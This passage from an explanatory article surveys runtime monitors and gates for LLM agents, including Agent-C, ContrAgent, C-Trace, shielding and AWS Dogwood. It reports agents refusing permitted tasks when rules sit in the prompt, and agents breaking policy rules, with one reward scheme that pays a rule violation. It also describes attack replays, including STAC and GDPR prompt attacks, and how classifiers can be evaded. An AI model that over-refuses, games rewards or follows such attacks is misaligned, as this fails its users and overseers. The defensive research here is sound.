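| TextWorld, a text game | Cook a meal | 4 | Take the knife only if you use it within four steps | 87–99% |
| ScienceWorld, simulated experiments | Use a thermometer | 5 | Measure substance B before putting it in a box | 98–99% |

Several language model agents received the tasks and the rules, and their actions formed the logs. The researchers then compared four ways of finding violations:

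- A model reads the whole log and the written rules, and marks each action as compliant or not.
- The model does the same with examples of compliance and violation for each rule.
- The model also receives a correct list of what is true at every step.
- A model labels each step, and a monitor works out the verdicts by progression.

Software produced perfect labels by reading each environment's state directly, and the monitor computed the correct verdicts from them. Each method's F1 score combines the share of its reported verdicts that are correct with the share of correct verdicts that it reports. A method that finds 8 of 10 violations and raises 2 false alarms scores 0.8. In the paper's charts of F1 scores averaged over 40 runs, the fourth method scored highest in all three environments. Even small models used as labellers scored higher than the largest models used as judges, including Gemini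 2.5 Pro, which costs far more to run.

Giving a judge correct labels did not reliably improve its score, which suggests that the judges had trouble working out the order of events as well as recognising them.

The comparison slightly favours the monitor because the correct answers come from the same formulas it uses, so any disagreement about what a written rule means counts against the judge. But unclear wording probably does not explain the gap. In a separate test with seven kinds of rule, the researchers gave models an informal version of each rule, a precise version, and a precise version with the LTL formula, and none of these reliably improved accuracy.

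Alamdari and colleagues call the models highly effective labellers, but this fits IPC-Trucks less well than the other two environments. In IPC-Trucks, models of very different sizes all got more than a fifth of the labels wrong. A likely reason is that some labels, such as whether a storage area is free, depend on earlier actions rather than the text of the current one. The accuracy figures also do not show how many events the models missed. If an event happens at 2% of steps, a labeller that always answers "no" is 98% accurate but misses every occurrence.

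### Distance, number of rules and newer models

Alamdari and colleagues tested reasoning about order separately, using artificial logs that needed almost no interpretation. A typical step reads "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". The simple rule requires one event and, at some later step, another. The complex rule allows 16 different sequences. A toucan must appear, then a crane or a pelican, with further choices after each, and every sequence ends with a deer. Half the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

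| What the researchers increased | Result with the simple rule | Result with the complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models got worse from about 10 steps and fell almost to guessing, while the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models also got worse, and smaller ones fell to guessing |
| Number of rules checked at once, from 1 to 20 | Smaller models got notably worse | The strongest models also got worse |
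| Number of things described at each step | Smaller models got worse, while the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models also got worse |

The researchers did not run their monitor on these logs, because it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct, no matter how far apart the two events are.

The paper lists seven models, all from 2024 or 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models can probably handle longer logs and more complex rules, since the strongest models in the study already managed the simple rule across 1,000 steps. But in the comparison by Li and colleagues described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, still missed a third of the violations in runs where order mattered.

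The models in the artificial tests also had to answer directly, without tools. A current agent could write a short script that searches the log for the two events and compares their positions. That script would be a monitor, and Alamdari and colleagues propose studying monitors that language models write as code.

### Acting on a predicted violation

Alamdari and colleagues also built a monitor that tries to prevent violations. At each step, it samples several possible continuations from a language model and calculates the share that break a rule within the next three steps. If that share reaches a threshold, the system intervenes. Suppose the purchasing agent has $1,300 left and seven of ten sampled continuations include the $1,700 payment to supplier A. The estimated risk of breaking R1 is then 70%, so the system would intervene if the threshold were 50%.

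The researchers tried three interventions:

| Intervention | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Resample | Generates five outputs and uses the one with the fewest predicted violations |
| Remind | Adds what remains of the rule to the prompt in plain language and tells the model to double-check |
| Switch | Takes the next action from a copy of the model that receives the rules but not the task |

They tested these in the same three environments with somewhat different tasks, such as delivering 5 packages instead of 20, and ran each method 40 times. In every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced the rate of violations, though the size of the reduction varied. Task rewards did not fall significantly, even with the interventions that ignored the task.

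A company would have to choose one intervention in advance, so "at least one of three" is a weaker result than it may seem. The researchers also chose models that could follow instructions but still broke rules fairly often, so the benefit may be smaller for the strongest models.

The predictions are also incomplete because, beyond the next step, the sampled continuations contain only the model's own outputs and no new replies from the environment. If a supplier replies with a higher price, none of the samples will include that reply. A gate that checks the actual request does not depend on such predictions.

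### Replaying recorded attacks

A labeller can only find events that the trace contains. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applied temporal rules only to runs that other researchers had already recorded. The main tests used a GPT-4o agent's AgentDojo runs and 483 attacks from STAC, a benchmark in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one.

The five rules in the study all require an approval before a risky action. The risky actions are deleting things, turning off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. The first rule is:

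G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a))

The labeller searches tool names for keywords, such as "delete" for destructive actions and "confirm" for approvals. In one STAC attack, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool that confirms the deletion, and deletes the record. The labeller ignores the first two calls, labels the third an approval, and labels the fourth a destructive action. The approval comes first, so the monitor does not report a violation.

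| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

Four monitoring programs flagged the same 347 STAC attacks. Because they all used the same labels, their agreement shows that they evaluated the formulas consistently but doesn't show that the labels were right.

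The rules flagged many harmless runs because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and cannot respond to the agent's proposals. Because approved(a) is always false, the rule above becomes "never delete anything", and the other four become similar bans. A list of risky tool types would give the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where the agent's ordinary work is moving money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. A user who asks an agent to pay a bill has arguably approved the payment, but a labeller that checks only for approval tools cannot detect that.

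The recordings also had no timestamps, only the order of the calls, so the researchers tested rules with time windows on logs they wrote themselves. One rule allows an export of data only within 24 hours of consent. The monitor accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged one made 48 hours after. This confirms that the logic handles time correctly, but invented logs cannot show how often agents break such rules.

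Approvals do appear in recordings where users can respond. The researchers also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer service benchmark τ²-bench. τ-bench's policies require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing a record. In 1,039 of the runs (52.5%), the user explicitly gave permission before the agent made a change. But none of the benchmark's 26 tools is an approval tool, so a labeller that uses only tool names would miss all of these approvals.

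Matching keywords in tool names can also produce wrong labels. The first list of approval keywords included "ack", meant for tools that acknowledge something. Those letters also occur in "slack", so the labeller mistook 595 calls that added or removed Slack users for approvals. Each false approval switched off all the rules for the rest of its run. Fixing this mistake raised the share of successful attacks flagged in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. On 54 tool names that the researchers had labelled by hand, the corrected labeller found 84% of the correct labels, and 90% of the labels it assigned were correct.

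Rules that use more of the history did better. In the banking tasks, replacing the rule about moving money with one that flags a payment only if the payee has not already appeared in the account data cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 44.0% to 24.0%, while the share of successful attacks flagged fell only from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs. Across all the models in AgentDojo's recordings, the new rule cleared 75 of 700 harmless banking runs that the old one had flagged.

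### What a trace should record

A monitor cannot trust a history that outsiders can write to. To address this and the missing approvals and times, the paper first proposes that every event in the trace have twelve fields. The last column of the table gives possible uses of these fields for the purchasing company.

| Fields | What they record | Use in the purchasing run |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | When the event happened | Apply a deadline to R4 |
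| actor, tool, action | Who did what, and with which tool | Tell a payment from a balance check |
| object, recipient | What the action affected and who received it | Match each payment to a verified supplier |
| source, trust_domain | Where information came from and how far to trust it | Ignore bank details that arrive in an email |
| approval_id, session_id | Which approval and which session the event belongs to | Stop one approval from covering two payments |
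| state_before, state_after | The state of the affected system on either side of the action | Check that a payment went through |

The benchmarks already record the tool and the action, and often the object or recipient. According to the paper, the harness has all twelve values when the agent calls a tool, so recording them would take little extra work. But a field for approvals stays empty if the user never has a chance to approve anything. None of the twelve fields records an amount, so a monitor for R1 would need an extra field or the account balance before and after each payment.

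### Carrying uncertainty into the verdict

Even with a complete trace, it can be unclear whether an email contained a warning. A labeller can give a probability, but an ordinary monitor accepts only true or false. The usual solution is a threshold, such as treating every label with a probability above 50% as true. This discards how uncertain each label was, which matters when a decision depends on several uncertain labels.

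*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to send text to an outside service. The text depends on two earlier messages, and the policy forbids sending it if either message refers to a particular company. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 for the first message and 0.25 for the second. A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message classifies neither as referring to the company, so it allows the agent to send the text. But the chance that at least one message refers to the company is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

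Their system keeps the probabilities and applies one threshold at the end, to the chance that the action breaks the policy. It calculates the highest chance of a violation that is consistent with the individual probabilities, without assuming that errors are independent. In another of their examples, an agent removes sensitive data from one file, combines the result with a second file, and sends a copy to an outside company. There is a 90% chance that the first file is sensitive, a 20% chance that the second is, and a 10% chance that the redaction tool fails.

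| After this step | Chance of sensitive data, if independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Redact the first file | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 10% |
| Add the second file | 9% + 20% − 1.8% = 27.2% | 10% + 20% = 30% |
| Copy the result | 27.2% | 30% |

In the worst case, the tool fails only when the first file is sensitive, so the chance that sensitive data remains is 10%. This also never coincides with a sensitive second file, so the two chances add up. If the company blocks any transfer with a risk of 30% or more, the system blocks this one, while a calculation that assumes independence allows it. Assuming independence is especially misleading if the agent runs the same redaction tool twice. It would put the chance of two failures at 1%, but a tool that misses something once will probably miss it again.

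The same reasoning applies to the cancellation fee. Suppose a labeller gives a 70% chance that one email warned the customer about the fee and a 60% chance that another did. If the agent then cancels the order, the chance that it gave no warning is 12% if the labels are independent, and could be as high as 30% if they are not.

The company has to measure the error rates first. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest testing each tool on examples with known answers and using a statistical upper bound on its failure rate. At 95% confidence, a labeller that makes no mistakes in 100 trials could still have an error rate of almost 3%. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is at most 1% takes about 300 trials without a mistake.

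Calculating the exact worst case means solving a linear programme with a variable for every combination of true and false facts, so its size doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues solve a smaller problem that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its answer is never below the exact worst case, so it can block more than the exact calculation would, but never less. On two sets of recorded agent runs, solving the smaller problem took an average of 0.2 and 0.3 seconds.

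On recorded terminal commands from the Intercode benchmark, with a risk limit of 20%, the system blocked every run that the exact calculation would have blocked. A method that assumed independence blocked 60% of those runs, and separate thresholds on each label blocked 72%. The researchers generated the probabilities for this test at random and used the exact worst case as the correct answer, so the results show that the shortcut is accurate but do not measure how many real leaks it would stop.

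The worst case becomes less useful as runs get longer. If the labeller misses 1% of events, the chance of at least one miss in 100 events is 63% when the misses are independent, but 100% in the worst case. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that on long runs their estimate can approach 100% even when every individual probability is tiny. The monitor would then block almost everything unless the company knows enough about how the errors are related to rule out the worst combinations.

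The method also assumes that attackers cannot affect the error rates. An attacker who learns which wording the classifier misses can use it every time, so the rate measured on ordinary messages no longer applies.

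## Checking an agent's steps before they happen

A formal rule can be applied at four points: while the model writes a tool call, after the call is written but before it is executed, after the run, and during training. The table shows how applying a rule at each point would deal with event 6 of the purchasing run, the $1,700 payment that breaks R1.

| Where the rule acts | Effect on event 6 | Main weakness |
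|---|---|---|
| While the model writes the call | Software discards the call and the model writes something else | Needs control over how the model generates text |
| Before the harness executes the call | A gate refuses the payment and tells the agent why | The agent has to find another way to finish |
| After the run | The run gets a lower score | The company has already spent $5,400 |
| During training | The model becomes less likely to propose the payment | Guarantees nothing about any single run |

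AWS's Dogwood policies, for example, act as gates.

### Stopping a call while the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which checks tool calls as part of text generation. Developers write rules in a small language with five basic forms:

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before | Whenever the agent calls one tool, it must have called another earlier |
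| After | Whenever the agent calls one tool, it must call another later |
| Seq | The run must contain one call followed by another |
| Forall | Every call to a tool must meet a condition |
| Exists | At least one call to a tool must meet a condition |

In slightly simplified notation, R3 becomes:

Before(pay(supplier = s), True, v: verify(supplier = u), u = s and output(v) = "valid")

Here "True" applies the rule to every payment. A condition in its place could limit the rule to payments above $1,000, for example. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, with t and t′ standing for positions in the trace:

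∀t (tool(t) = pay → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ tool(t′) = verify ∧ supplier(t′) = supplier(t) ∧ output(t′) = valid))

Rules can also use facts that are not in the trace. In one of the paper's examples, a shop pays refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, so Agent-C looks up how the customer paid. None of the five forms adds up amounts, so R1 would need a similar lookup that returns the total paid so far.

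With an open-weight model, Agent-C works as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where the tool expects a number, Agent-C deletes it and the model tries again.
3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true.
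4. If Z3 finds a solution, the harness executes the call. Otherwise, Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool name, and the model writes another, with a penalty for repeating itself.
5. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C puts an error message in the trace, and the model sees it at the next step.

In step 3, Z3 looks for a continuation of the run that keeps every rule. If the agent skips event 4 and then tries to pay B, no such continuation exists, because no later event can supply the missing earlier verification. An open order does not block anything, since the agent can still close it later.

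When the model writes a final answer, Z3 checks whether the run may end there. If an order is still open, Agent-C ends the run with an error marker. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally follows all the rules, but the proof does not cover runs that end with the error marker. Agent-C therefore reports a violation of R4 but does not prevent it.

For this method, Agent-C needs the probability of every possible next token, which companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal. With those models, it waits for the complete call, checks it, and prompts the model again if the call fails the check. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B. The model solved 42.1% of retail tasks when Agent-C deleted part of the text and had it continue, compared with 36.5% when Agent-C prompted it again. Deleting and continuing also discarded far fewer tokens.

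### How Agent-C performed

The main tests used τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. The two rival guards were AgentSpec, which applies rules triggered by particular events, and DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model that checks each call against the written policy. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed without breaking a rule.

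| Model and tasks | No guard | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5% | 9.6% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 17.0% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5% | Not tested | Not tested | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | Not tested | Not tested | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0% | Not tested | Not tested | 73.6% |
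| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | Not tested | Not tested | 42.8% |

No run with Agent-C broke a rule. Without a guard, Qwen3-32B kept the rules in 37.7% of retail runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept them in 93.0% of retail runs and 70.0% of airline runs. In 17 further retail tasks, a customer asked for something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 29% of these tasks without a guard and in none with Agent-C.

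The perfect record follows from the design, as long as the formal rules are right. The gain in completed tasks is more informative, but part of it comes from the scoring, which counts a completed task as a failure if the agent broke a rule. The gains are also small for the strongest models. The conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports lower completion rates than the 2025 preprint, and gains of about three points for both closed models.

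Some τ-bench rules require the customer's confirmation, so the researchers added a tool that the model calls to record it. The set-up relies on the model to call this tool only after the customer has agreed, because calling it earlier would also satisfy the formal rule.

With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 333 seconds without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard.

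### Separating the agent's failures from the environment's

Suppose the service that verifies bank details goes down, and the agent cannot finish its purchases. A report that simply lists a failed rule would not show whether the agent or the service was at fault. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, address this with assume-guarantee contracts, an idea from engineering design. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep as long as the assumption holds. A contract for R3 and supplier B could be:

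Assumption: G ¬error(verify)
Guarantee: ¬pay(B) W verify(B)

Their system, ContrAgent, tracks the two formulas separately and gives one of three verdicts:

| Assumption | Guarantee | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Broken beyond repair | Any | The environment is at fault |
| Not broken beyond repair | Broken beyond repair | The agent is at fault |
| Not broken beyond repair | Not broken beyond repair | The contract is still active |

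Assumptions have to be narrow, because a broken assumption releases the agent from its guarantee. If the verification service returned one error, a later payment to an unverified supplier would not count against the agent when ContrAgent scored the recorded run. During a live run, ContrAgent also blocks events that break an assumption. It can withhold a faulty tool result from the agent, but this doesn't undo anything the tool has already done.

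Unlike Agent-C, ContrAgent reminds the agent of unfinished obligations when the agent tries to end the run. If the agent still does not act, the contract fails. ContrAgent can also count calls and tokens, but none of its listed functions adds up payments, so R1 would need a new counter.

The same contracts can score recorded runs. Xiao and colleagues replayed runs from 23 models on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer service procedures. The contracts wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs for 19 of the models. They caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the missed runs to violations that no contract covered.

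### Rules about consent and erasure

A gate can enforce rules about personal data only if it remembers what the user has agreed to. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, tested this with C-Trace, a gate that enforces four principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They used agents for retail, air travel, healthcare and banking, all built on GPT-4o mini and instructed to do whatever the user asked. Attackers tried to make the agents break each principle. The table shows how often they succeeded against the retail agent with attack prompts from published collections. Presidio is Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data.

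| Attack | No guard | Keyword filter | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send marketing without consent | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Use data for an undeclared purpose | 78% | 78% | 78% | 0% |
| Collect unnecessary data | 100% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Disclose data after an erasure request | 96% | 90% | 96% | 0% |

The rules about consent and erasure depend on earlier events, so a filter that reads one message at a time cannot apply them. The rule about purposes does not need memory. C-Trace succeeded on that rule because it had a list of the allowed purposes, and a simpler filter with the same list could have succeeded too.

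C-Trace records consent only when the application itself receives it, for example through an opt-in form. A user cannot change the record by writing "I already consented yesterday". This keeps attackers from creating their own approvals.

The 0% figures assume that the labeller finds every piece of personal data. When the researchers made it miss 10% of the data categories at random, up to 12% of actual violations got through, depending on the attack and the agent. When it missed 50%, up to 60% got through. Adding false categories at a rate of 10% made the gate block up to 16% of harmless conversations. The checks took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event.

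### Refusing a step that leads to a dead end

A gate that checks each rule separately can let an agent reach a state where it can no longer keep all of them. Suppose the company requires the agent to close every order (R4) and forbids it to close orders after it has closed the month's accounts. If the agent proposes to close the accounts while an order is open, neither rule alone forbids the call, but afterwards the agent cannot keep both. Agent-C would block the call because Z3 checks all the rules together and finds no continuation that satisfies them. ContrAgent checks each contract independently during a run, so it would allow the call.

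Even Agent-C would miss the earlier dead end with R1 and R4, because the dead end depends on prices the rules do not mention: $1,800 and $1,700 for A's order, $1,500 to cancel it, and $1,900 for B's invoice.

Shielding avoids such dead ends by refusing an action as soon as it would make a violation unavoidable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed a method that builds a shield automatically from a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. In general, the software combines the rule's automaton with the environment model, as in the product described earlier, and works backwards:

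1. Mark every state where the rule is already broken.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are no new states to mark.

The shield then allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. For R4, the states marked first are those where the run has ended with an order open. The run also needs a step limit, because otherwise the agent could avoid these states by waiting forever.

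In the purchasing example, the cheapest way to close A's order after the first instalment is to cancel it for $1,500, so the shield has to keep $1,500 in reserve until the agent has paid for the order in full.

| Proposed payment | Budget before | Budget after | Check of R1 alone | Shield for R1 and R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 to A | $5,000 | $3,200 | Allows | Allows |
| $1,900 to B | $3,200 | $1,300 | Allows | Refuses |
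| $1,700 to A instead | $3,200 | $1,500 | Allows | Allows |

After the last payment, the agent can confirm the order for free. B's invoice remains unpaid, but none of the four rules requires the agent to pay it.

The shield works only if the model of the environment is right. If A could raise the cancellation fee to $2,000, the reserve would have to be $1,700, the price of the second instalment. If A could raise any of its prices without limit, no reserve would be safe, and the shield would refuse to place the order. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach. In all their experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases they learned better. Those agents were not language models, and their environments were easier to model than the one a purchasing agent works in. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding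 by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to learn the environment model, which can help when nobody can write one down, but a learned model can also be wrong.

A company that knows its suppliers' terms may not need the full method. It could write the result as an ordinary rule, "keep $1,500 in reserve while an order with A is open", which a gate could enforce with a running total.

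### What the agent does after a refusal

A refusal helps only if the agent then finds an acceptable way to continue. Elkoussy and Perez tested this with AgentLTL, their system for scoring and gating runs. The agents had to follow procedures such as fetching a list of numbers, sending even and odd numbers to different tools, and adding up the results. The tools did simple arithmetic and had neutral names such as "tool_a". Seven models each did 360 runs in each of three settings:

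- No enforcement: AgentLTL only scores the finished run.
- Block-and-warn: the gate refuses a call that breaks a rule and sends a warning, but if the agent immediately repeats the identical call, the gate lets it through.
- Soft-block: the gate refuses the call every time, and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

The scores below are the weighted share of rules that the agents kept, from 0 to 1.

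| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved the scores of five of the seven models. The two it made worse already had the highest scores without it. Soft-block left three models with lower scores than no enforcement, because a run that ends early never reaches its remaining required steps. Elkoussy and Perez say they cannot yet explain in general when enforcement helps or hurts.

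Block-and-warn would not enforce R1, since an agent could get the $1,700 payment through by repeating it. The agents rarely did this, but a spending cap has to hold even when they do. A company could instead refuse the payment every time and let the run continue, as ContrAgent does by default.

Some agents give up after a refusal. In ContrAgent's live tests on SOPBench, the share of permitted healthcare tasks that the agent completed fell from 90% to 83%. The agent could have tried again but did not. ContrAgent's refusal messages name the missing step, for example "call check_policy first", to make recovery easier.

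Agent-C and C-Trace can sometimes replace or edit a bad call so that the agent doesn't have to handle a refusal. Agent-C deletes the call and has the model write another, much like the resampling intervention described earlier. C-Trace can remove an unnecessary field, such as a date of birth, from a tool call and then check the call again. Editing calls suits rules about what data to send, but not R1. A gate that reduced a $1,700 payment to $1,300 would stay within the cap but underpay the supplier.

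Elkoussy and Perez's tests used tools with no lasting effects, so they could not show the damage that a halt halfway through a transaction can do, as described earlier.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in a gate

The SOPBench tests compare a gate with written instructions. Xiao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 tasks in each of seven areas of customer service, such as banking, hotels and libraries. The rules permitted some requests and forbade others. In the prompt condition, the agent read the rules. In the judge condition, a second language model checked each call against them. ContrAgent enforced the rules without adding them to the prompt.

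| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | None (1.96 s in total) |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt worked well as a safeguard, but it also made the agent refuse many requests that the rules allowed. This got worse as the number of rules grew:

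| Number of rules | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks completed, prompt | 87% | 62% | 73% | 48% | 18% |
| Permitted tasks completed, ContrAgent | 78% | 77% | 86% | 83% | 100% |
| Forbidden tasks blocked, prompt | 100% | 98% | 83% | 90% | 84% |
| Forbidden tasks blocked, ContrAgent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |

With only one or two rules, the prompt was as safe as the gate and completed more tasks. The gate helps most with longer procedures and weaker models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, the prompt blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while the ContrAgent gate still blocked 98%. Behind the gate, the smaller model completed 68% of permitted tasks, compared with 90% for the larger model, since a gate cannot make an agent more capable.

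These results probably make the gate look somewhat better than it is. Xiao and colleagues built the contracts from SOPBench's procedures, which already come as structured sets of conditions, so the test mostly leaves out errors in translating a manual into contracts. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may follow long instructions better. On τ-bench, unguarded GPT-5 agents had the policy in their prompts but still broke a rule in about 8% of ordinary retail runs and 29% of airline runs.

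A company can use both a prompt and a gate. The prompt states the agent's goals, including obligations such as R4 that the gate cannot enforce by refusing steps, which follows from Schneider's result on halting monitors. The gate can refuse forbidden steps when the agent ignores or misreads the prompt.

### Scoring runs and training on the score

Formal rules can also show when an agent reached the right result in a forbidden way. Xiao and colleagues applied 37 rules to 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-bench, which ordinarily checks only the final state of the database. GPT-4.1 completed 40% of airline tasks correctly in all four attempts, but only 28% when every attempt also had to follow the rules. Claude 3.7's score fell to zero in all three domains, almost entirely because it wrote to the user and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. Without that rule, it scored 59% in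 retail, 26% in airline and 19% in telecom. A company therefore has to decide how much each rule matters before combining them into one score.

Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight for this purpose:

score = 1 − (total weight of broken rules ÷ total weight of all rules)

If R1 to R4 have equal weights, the purchasing run that breaks only R1 scores 0.75. If R1 has a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1, it scores 1 − 5/8 = 0.375.

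They also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with a reward based half on this score, a quarter on the correctness of the answer, and a quarter on similarity to a model solution. The training set had 300 short tasks. The table compares the model before and after training.

| Test | Rule score before | After | Correct answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar procedures with new numbers | 0.564 | 0.850 | 4.8% | 67.5% |
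| Procedures absent from training | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Unfamiliar tool names | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

The gains on unfamiliar procedures and tool names suggest that the model learned something general about following steps in order. On the full benchmark, it also made 9.1 tool calls per run instead of 50.5. But this comparison does not separate the effect of the rule score from that of the other two parts of the reward.

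Partial credit gives the model useful feedback when it follows some rules and breaks others. With a similar aim, Adalat and Belardinelli's *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* uses a quantitative version of LTL to build monitors that give rewards throughout a run, because an agent learns little from a single reward at the end of a long task.

Partial credit also lets an agent earn more reward by breaking a rule to get a better answer. With four equally weighted rules, breaking one lowers Elkoussy and Perez's reward by 0.125, while a correct answer earns 0.225 more than a wrong one in the right format. If an agent can get the correct answer only by breaking one rule, and its similarity to the model solution stays the same, it gains 0.1 by breaking the rule. Raising the weight of R1 would remove this incentive, but a fixed weight has the same weakness as a fixed penalty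 on spending, because the agent still gains by breaking the rule whenever the benefit is large enough. A company that needs R1 to hold in every run would still need a gate in front of the payment tool.

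## Keeping running totals in deployed systems

A gate that enforces R1 has to keep its own running total, because the payment tool handles one payment at a time. Companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud can write such a gate in Dogwood, the policy language that AWS released in August 2026. Dogwood extends Cedar, an older AWS language whose decisions depend only on the current request, so Cedar can enforce the $2,000 limit on single payments but not R1 or R3.

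### How Dogwood extends Cedar

A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action under the conditions in its "when" clause. Dogwood adds a "when temporal" clause, whose conditions can refer to earlier events. These events come from the gateway, the AWS service through which an agent's tool calls reach the tools. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a permitted call that completes leaves a response event in the history, and a call that a policy refuses leaves an error event. Policies can also refer to request events, which exist as soon as the agent makes the call.

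According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the engine first evaluates the temporal condition against the event history and adds the result to the request as an extra field. Cedar then makes the decision as usual. The temporal conditions use a subset of metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), and the main operators are shorthand for longer MFOTL formulas.

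| Operator | What it finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| formerly within | Whether a matching event happened in the time window | Allow a share sale if someone approved it in the past hour |
| since within | Whether a condition has held ever since some event in the window | Allow a large trade if no trade has completed since the last approval |
| count | How many matching events happened in the window | Allow three messages in ten minutes |
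| sum | The total of some amount over the matching events | Stop trading once a session reaches its limit |

### R3 and R1 as policies

In the style of AWS's published examples, R3 looks like this:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"pay_supplier", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"verify_bank_details"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
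      input.supplier: context.input.supplier,
      output.valid: true
    }
};
```

| Part of the policy | Meaning |
|---|---|
| permit (…) | The policy can allow any user's agent to call the payment tool |
| when temporal | The condition is about earlier events |
| formerly within 24h | A matching event happened in the last 24 hours |
| verify_bank_details, response | The event was a completed verification, not just a requested one |
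| eventResource: resource | The verification went through the same gateway as the payment |
| input.supplier: context.input.supplier | The agent verified the same supplier that it now wants to pay |
| output.valid: true | The verification service found the bank details valid |

R1 needs a sum:

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"pay_supplier", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
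    ((sum x for (x: Long), (i: Timepoint). where
        (formerly within 24h
          (AgentCore::Action::"pay_supplier"::request{
             input.amount: x, eventResource: resource} && tp(i))))
      == spent && spent > 5000)
};
```

| Part of the policy | Meaning |
|---|---|
| forbid (…) | The policy can refuse calls to the payment tool |
| exists (spent: Long) | "spent" is a name for the total, a whole number of dollars |
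| sum x for x, i | Add up the amounts x, with one entry for each payment i |
| formerly within 24h, pay_supplier, request | Include every payment that the agent requested in the last 24 hours |
| tp(i) | i is the payment's position in the history, so two payments of $900 count as two |
| == spent && spent > 5000 | Refuse the call if the total is above $5,000 |

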